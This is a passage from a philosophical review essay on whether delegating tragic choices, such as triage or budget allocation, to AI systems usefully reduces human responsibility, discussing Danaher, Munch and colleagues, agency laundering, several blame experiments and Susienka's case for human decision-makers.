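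Danaher concedes that some systems will have this effect, but says designers can also build systems that combine many considerations without revealing how they weigh them. He thinks this opacity, which critics usually regard as a defect, may sometimes be an advantage in tragic choices because it makes reduced-cost delegation possible.

This seems hard to reconcile with his demand for confidence that the system engages with the moral trade-offs. If nobody can tell how it weighs them, the confidence would have to come from its results. An auditor could count the system's errors in each group without knowing how it works inside, but someone would then have to decide whether figures like the table's 20% and 5% were acceptable. If nobody counts the errors, the trade-off stays hidden, but the confidence has no basis.

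Perhaps a few auditors could examine the trade-offs so that judges, doctors and the public don't have to. That would concentrate the burden on the auditors, much as social media companies concentrate a similar burden on moderators, and would leave everyone else close to illusionism.

Danaher accepts that his position involves a "meta-tragedy", because all three ways of coping have drawbacks and choosing between them is itself a kind of tragic choice. A hospital that delegates still gives up the honesty and the practice in judgement that come with deciding for itself. Designers face a similar conflict over whether their systems should display trade-offs or hide them. Danaher regards the meta-tragedy as a feature of his argument, since he claims only to reduce moral burdens. But it could lead to a regress. If it is unfair to expect people to answer for tragic choices, it seems unfair to expect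 them to answer for this one, and they might want to delegate it too. His caveats rule that out by requiring people to judge carefully when to delegate, so at least one tragic choice stays with humans.

### A case for gaps without tragedy

Munch and colleagues agree that some responsibility gaps are welcome, but their argument does not depend on a dilemma or on distress. Following the philosopher Victor Tadros, they argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. This gives us a *pro tanto* reason to welcome gaps, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, so we could still be right to avoid most gaps in practice.

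In Munch and colleagues' main example, a government must choose between human caseworkers and an AI system to process applications for financial aid. Both make the same number and kinds of errors, some of which deny people money they are owed, so the applicants fare equally badly under both. But a caseworker's error does further harm, because it makes her responsible for wronging someone. She may suffer blame, punishment or a guilty conscience. More controversially, they claim that her life goes worse even if nobody finds out and she feels nothing.

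Munch and colleagues support the controversial claim with a case called Fight. Your daughter Anna and a woman named Dora are in hospital with equally severe injuries. One attacked the other, who fought back in permissible self-defence, but you don't know who attacked whom. They think you should hope, for Anna's sake, that she was not the attacker. This seems right even if nobody will ever find out, or if both women die and only you see the evidence, so the reason cannot be that Anna might later face punishment or other trouble.

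The case shows more clearly that wrongdoing is bad for a person than that a responsibility gap would help. A parent presumably hopes that Anna behaved well, and would be less comforted to learn that she had wanted to attack Dora but a locked door had stopped her. Automation resembles the locked door because it removes the opportunity to do wrong without changing the person's character.

Their third case, Co-Workers, has the same difficulty. Smith and Jones screen job applications and reject black applicants because of their race. Smith enjoys it, and Jones no longer cares. The company cannot replace them with other people but could replace them with an AI system. Neither man faces a dilemma or feels any distress, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to spare them the decision. Munch and colleagues think automation would make the two men's lives go better by removing their wrongdoing. That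 may be true, but the applicants' interests are a far stronger reason to replace the men, and those interests would count just as much if someone remained responsible for the system.

Retributivists, who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, might see no reason to spare them. Munch and colleagues reply that there is a limit to how much suffering people deserve. A caseworker who wrongs an applicant because of misleading information, through no fault of her own, may suffer far more than she deserves.

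The symmetry objection, as they call it, is that if responsibility for a wrong decision makes a life worse, responsibility for a right one makes it better, and automation removes both. They offer two replies. The first is that wrong decisions may count for more. Suppose each right decision is worth +10 to the person who makes it and each wrong one −10. A recruiter who judges two applications correctly scores +20, and so does one who judges three correctly and rejects a fourth applicant out of racial prejudice. Most people would still rather be the first recruiter. But this preference may reflect only concern for the rejected applicant, and prejudice is much worse than a caseworker's honest mistake.

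The other reply assumes that right and wrong decisions count equally. If people decide correctly only 40% of the time, their average score is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 per decision, whereas a machine for which nobody is responsible scores zero. This reply works only for very poor decision-makers. People who are right 90% of the time average +8, and a wrong decision would have to count more than nine times as much as a right one for the machine to score higher.

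According to the paternalism objection, taking decisions away from people for their own good insults them. Doctors would rightly protest if a hospital replaced them to save them from wrongdoing. Munch and colleagues answer that the objection affects only what we should do and does not show that the gap has no value. If a hospital automates for speed or accuracy, the gap is an added benefit. They accept that skilled work and the freedom to make serious decisions can give a life meaning.

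Danaher faces a similar problem, because the Cornell students who disliked choosing had little desire for the doctors to choose instead. Moderators may likewise dislike their work but not want to give it up. According to Elton, the moderators TikTok fired are fighting back.

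## Whether responsibility disappears, and whether it should

Handing hard choices to a machine is itself a choice, and whoever makes it may remain responsible for everything that follows from it. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci takes this view in *The Control Paradox* (2020). As Danaher reports the argument, delegation can spread responsibility to more people, but those who delegate lose none of their own.

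In an example Danaher adapts from Di Nucci, hospital managers must decide how much to spend on treating different illnesses. They let a machine divide the budget, and something later goes wrong. If they had divided the money themselves, they would have been responsible for the result, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should change that. A fault in the software might also implicate the manufacturer, but the managers still chose to settle the dilemma by delegating it.

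Danaher accepts that we can hold the managers responsible for deciding to delegate. But he denies that they keep, or ought to keep, all the responsibility they would otherwise have had.

He argues that deciding to delegate is causally and morally distant from making the tragic choice. The managers may have been entirely right to delegate even if the resulting budget is open to criticism. His model is again Raz's arbitrator, whose ruling is "sealed off" from the farmers' decision to ask for one. But the farmers don't have to defend the ruling because the arbitrator can, whereas nobody can defend the budget in the managers' place. The distance is also short in this case. An autonomous weapon may act before anyone can stop it, but the managers can read a budget before they spend any money. If they approve it, they adopt its choices as their own. They could promise in advance to accept whatever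 the machine proposed, but that would be reckless unless they had tested it, and the tests would show them roughly how it divides money.

Danaher also thinks that anyone who understands how hard tragic choices are should be slow to blame the managers for delegating. This is humane, but it leaves open whether the managers are responsible, and it applies equally to managers who draw up the budget themselves.

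In his most important reply, Danaher rejects the assumption in Di Nucci's example that the managers would have been responsible if they had decided without the machine. He thinks it is often unfair to expect anyone to take responsibility for a tragic choice, or to blame them for its outcome.

This answers Di Nucci but raises a serious problem. If the managers would not have deserved blame for drawing up the same budget themselves, the machine has not relieved them of any blame they deserved. It also has not opened a gap in Himmelreich's sense, which exists only if a human in the machine's place would have been responsible.

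Danaher could appeal to forward-looking responsibility instead. Dividing the budget was the managers' job, and once they delegate it, it may be nobody's job. That would be a real change even if they never deserved blame. But his caveat about reliability means someone has to check the system first. In a hospital, the managers would presumably do this, so they would have exchanged one duty for another that may be no less demanding.

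Danaher suggests that machines could be "the disruptive force we need" to break the habit of blaming people, ourselves included, for tragic choices. This hope depends on whether people really do blame less when a machine decides. The same leniency would also benefit people who deserve blame.

### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham, whose work Danaher discusses, call this danger *agency laundering*, which means obscuring one's own responsibility for an outcome by routing the decision through someone or something else. One of their examples is Facebook, whose automated system for suggesting audiences to advertisers facilitated anti-Semitic advertisements. When this became public, the company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility for what had already happened, citing the system's complexity. Rubel and colleagues find this excuse too convenient, because Facebook controlled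 how it used the algorithm, profited from the advertisements, and saved the cost of having people approve the audiences.

Danaher replies that agency laundering is a problem only where someone ought to take responsibility, and he doubts that anyone ought to in the case of tragic choices. This doesn't excuse Facebook, because refusing to help anti-Semites advertise would hardly have wronged anyone. Distinguishing tragic choices from other choices is a harder problem, because a company could describe almost any profitable decision as a painful trade-off, for example between free expression and safety, and claim that this was why it left the decision to a machine.

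Danaher's safeguard is to discuss openly, before delegating, whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits of delegating outweigh the loss of human agency. This would help, but those with the most to gain from delegating should not make the decision. An outside body would be more credible than the hospital's managers, and it would have to give reasons. The safeguard therefore makes someone answerable for the decision to delegate, so any remaining responsibility gap covers only the particular outcome.

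Danaher proposes social insurance for serious harms that nobody anticipated, with a fund that compensates the victims so that no individual has to be liable. He considers greater use of such funds, in place of traditional legal liability, an important implication of his argument. Compensation would no longer depend on finding someone to blame. But victims would not get an explanation from the fund, and organisations may have less incentive to take care unless those with worse systems pay more into it. Many of the losses in a tragic choice are also easy to foresee. A hospital that spends more on cancer knows that patients with other illnesses will wait longer, and it is unclear whether those patients would have a claim on the fund.

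Danaher acknowledges that his position conflicts with emerging law. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, although an amendment has postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The EU's new Product Liability Directive is closer to social insurance. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, including software, even if the manufacturers were not at fault, and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims can receive compensation without showing that anyone deserves blame, but they must show a defect, and a system that made a tragic choice exactly as its designers intended might not have one.

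In a Jotwell review, Crootof praises Danaher's article for challenging the assumption that responsibility is always good, and recommends it to lawyers even though it deals more with moral responsibility than with liability. Crootof expects to keep arguing for closing responsibility gaps, but with more nuance.

### Do people blame less when a machine decides?

In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl tested whether people escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. In 2019, 149 participants at a German university each had up to five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. They then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The algorithm made errors as often as the people in the room. The experimenters picked one of the ten answers at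 random, and a third person received a bonus if it was correct. That person could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 points, worth €4, and specified an amount for each possible outcome before learning what had happened. The table gives the average changes in points.

| | Own answer right | Delegate right | Own answer wrong | Delegate wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human delegate | +20.28 | +20.94 | +7.29 | +8.26 |
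| Machine delegate | +23.78 | +27.00 | +8.53 | +12.96 |

When the machine failed, people who had delegated to it received 4.43 points more than people whose own answer was wrong, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). With a human delegate, the difference was less than one point and not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment, and they worry that companies will take advantage of this.

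The result is fragile. All the averages are positive, so the "punishment" was typically a smaller reward. Feier and colleagues found a significant difference in one group but not in the other, which does not establish that delegating to a machine helped more than delegating to a person, and they don't report a direct test of this. People who delegated to the machine also received 3.22 points more when it succeeded, though that difference was not significant. Participants may simply have approved of using the machine. It is also unclear whether the decision-makers tried to exploit any leniency, since 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to another person, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

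A larger experiment, on advice rather than delegation, found that advice from a machine protected people from punishment no more than advice from a person did. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, asked 633 Americans to judge people who had either kept 100 points for themselves or kept 60 and given 40 to a charity. Some of these people had first read advice to be selfish or generous, from either a person or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The judges could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the person they were judging.

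The judges spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent less when the person had followed selfish advice, and almost the same amount whether that advice came from a human (4.35 points) or the AI (4.33). They spent more when the person had been selfish despite generous advice, averaging 6.21 points after human advice and 6.03 after AI advice. Leib and colleagues had recruited enough judges to have a 91% chance of detecting a one-point difference between human and AI advice.

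The judges also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all with the person who chose) to 100 (all with the adviser). The average was 37.79 when someone had followed selfish advice from a human and 35.74 when it came from the AI. This small, exploratory difference suggests, if anything, that people assign less responsibility to a machine adviser than to a human one. However, someone who takes advice still makes the choice, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who hand the choice over entirely.

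In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a support system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the participant's group. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

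Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those in any other group. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly, so a second option was enough to restore the feeling of responsibility. Participants with one option did not shift responsibility to the developer, since ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. This comes close to the relief Danaher expects from delegating to a machine. Faas and colleagues also asked about stress and blame but don't report the answers in this paper.

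The experiment also points to a danger in requiring human oversight, because participants with two options felt responsible for a crash that neither option could have prevented. Crootof recalls a similar argument against putting steering wheels in fully autonomous cars: after a fatal crash, the person inside might blame themselves for not intervening, even though no human could have reacted in time.

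None of these experiments involved a tragic choice. The puzzles had right answers, and keeping money from a charity is selfish rather than tragic. A lighter punishment also doesn't show that the decision-maker suffers less or deserves less punishment. A doctor whom nobody blames may still feel guilty, and a negligent manager may escape a penalty only because the software confused everyone. A better test of Danaher's hope would repeat the Cornell experiment about the premature baby, add a group in which an algorithm decides, and measure both the parents' distress and how much other people blame them.

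### What the affected person is owed

Patients and defendants may have a claim that doesn't depend on what the people deciding about them deserve. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Christine Susienka argues that people subject to certain grave decisions have a right to have a human make the decision and bear its moral weight, even if a machine would reach the same conclusion.

Susienka's main examples are judges and doctors, whose roles give them duties to particular people. The argument relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called *recognition respect*, the respect we owe people simply because they are moral agents. To show a defendant this respect, a judge must see him as a particular person, accept the sentence as her own judgement, and face what it will do to his life. Susienka thinks a machine cannot do this because it is not a moral agent and does not share human vulnerability.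 The machine also relies on statistics about other people, such as those who live in the same area as the defendant. A judge who merely reads out the machine's result does not show recognition respect either.

Susienka argues that outsourcing such decisions also harms the people who outsource them. A judge who must apply a law to the person in front of her has reason to keep asking whether the law is just, and citizens who leave these decisions to machines may stop feeling responsible for their society. Munch and colleagues, by contrast, think a caseworker's life can go better without responsibility for her wrong decisions.

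A natural compromise is to have a human review the machine's decision. Susienka doubts this would be enough, because reviewers under pressure to be efficient would seldom overrule the machine. Susienka also warns, citing a 2019 report by Karen Yeung for the Council of Europe, that the reviewers could become the moral crumple zones Elish describes.

Susienka does not mention Danaher. Susienka sets responsibility gaps aside in a footnote because the literature on them mostly concerns errors and bad outcomes, whereas Susienka's concern remains even when the decision is correct. But the two positions conflict directly, since Susienka wants a human to bear a burden that Danaher wants to remove.

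Danaher could answer that Susienka gives too little attention to the harm that bearing this weight can do. Susienka thinks a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold", which is plausible for a judge passing a single sentence. But a physician who had to choose between patients every night of an epidemic might burn out, and her later patients would suffer.

He could also argue that human judgement is not always more respectful in a tragic choice. A physician who gives the only ventilator to one patient may feel the full weight of the choice and still have to tell the other patient's family that she ranked him second. Some families might prefer to hear that a machine or a lottery had decided. Susienka considers the related point that a machine could treat everyone as equals by applying the same procedure to all of them, and answers that equal treatment is not the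 same as recognition. This is convincing for a criminal sentence, where the defendant can reasonably want someone to consider his particular case, but less so for triage if both patients have an equal claim and nothing about either of them settles the matter.

Alternatively, the machine could choose, and the physician could sit with the family, explain what happened and share their grief. Susienka would find this inadequate, because the physician has not made the judgement her own. The interviews by Botti and colleagues give Susienka some support. None of the French parents mentioned guilt, but their physicians had made the decision, so the parents' relief doesn't show that parents would be content if no human had made it.

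Susienka allows for exceptions, since a society might decide that a machine is the best option in some cases, and people who have suffered from biased human judges might prefer one. Danaher could propose adding tragic choices to these exceptions, at least where the people affected agree. A hospital might ask patients on admission whether a doctor or a machine should choose if they and another patient needed the same ventilator. But if the two patients gave different answers, someone would have to decide whose wish to follow.
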